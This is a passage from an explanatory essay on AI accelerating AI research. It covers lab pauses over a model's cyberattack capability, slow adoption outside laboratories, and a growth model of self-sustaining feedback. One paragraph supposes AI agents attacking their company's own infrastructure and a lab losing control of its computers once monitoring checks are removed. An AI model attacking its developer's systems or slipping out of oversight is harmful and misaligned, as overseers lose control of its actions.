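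The restrictions did not stop all research. On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that its new model Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, and it confined work on Astra to more secure systems. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent over the next week. Researchers switched to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. Kurzweil had described the same response to restrictions in stem-cell research.

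OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

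People were plainly frightened, but a manager would not need to feel fear to shut down a system whose agents were attacking the company's own infrastructure. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that human emotion holds back machine intelligence. In Simon's account, emotion functions as an alarm that interrupts other work, and a monitoring program can do the same. A laboratory that removed every such check would save the two weeks but might lose control of its computers.

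The effect on growth depends on how often people stop. A single two-week pause delays everything after it by two weeks. If a laboratory paused for two weeks after every eight weeks of work, it would progress at 80 per cent of its former speed, and the pauses would act as a speed multiplier. If every new model needed a two-week human review, however quickly the machines had built it, the review would be an essential step.

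### Adoption outside the laboratory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and institutions determine how fast AI changes the world. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption takes longest because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for instance, needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs. In risky areas such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further, often for good reasons.

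The software firm's experience fits this argument. It encouraged its engineers to use AI and set no limit on their use, yet their output took ten months to double.

However, slow adoption by customers need not limit research inside a laboratory. A hospital might take ten years to trust an AI system with diagnosis, while the company that built the system can use it to write code on the day it finishes training. Much of the acceleration that METR measured came from models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger about the economy than about how quickly AI can improve.

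Institutions could still slow the laboratories in two ways. First, customers help to pay for the computers, so slow adoption could eventually leave less money for research. Second, AI researchers have their own customs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the field has tended to crowd around popular ideas and neglect others, as when most researchers ignored neural networks for decades. In that case, tradition did hold back machine intelligence. AI agents that learned from the same researchers' papers might repeat the pattern, so the problem could remain after machines took over the work, even though the delay caused by human reading time would disappear.

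### Whether the feedback sustains itself

By late 2026, AI was probably speeding up AI research at one leading company by somewhat less than a factor of two. This does not show that growth was explosive, because a one-time increase in pace could produce the same figures as the start of a continuing acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note METR published in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

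In the growth equation, software progress accelerates only if better software adds research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find. While people still do part of the work, doubling the quality of the software less than doubles the total effort. Let m be the exponent on research effort and b measure how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If m is 0.6 and b is 0.3, each doubling of software quality has to raise the effort by at least 41 per cent. If b is 0.5, the minimum is 78 per cent.

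METR's estimates imply that AI sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. If m is 0.6, that would take about 2.4 times as much research effort. Suppose better software alone supplied the extra effort. If b is 0.3, the feedback would be strong enough as long as the software doubled no more than about 2.5 times while the effort grew by that much. If b is 0.5, the limit would be about 1.5 doublings. Anthropic has not published the number of doublings, and estimates of b are no more certain than those of r.

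The models became more useful partly because of better software and partly because the companies kept adding computing power, which improved the models and let researchers run more copies of them. An acceleration that depends on this spending would fade when the spending levelled off, as it does in Kurzweil's equations. The clearest evidence of self-sustaining feedback would be progress that kept accelerating at a laboratory whose computing power had stopped growing, but no leading laboratory has yet been in that position for long.
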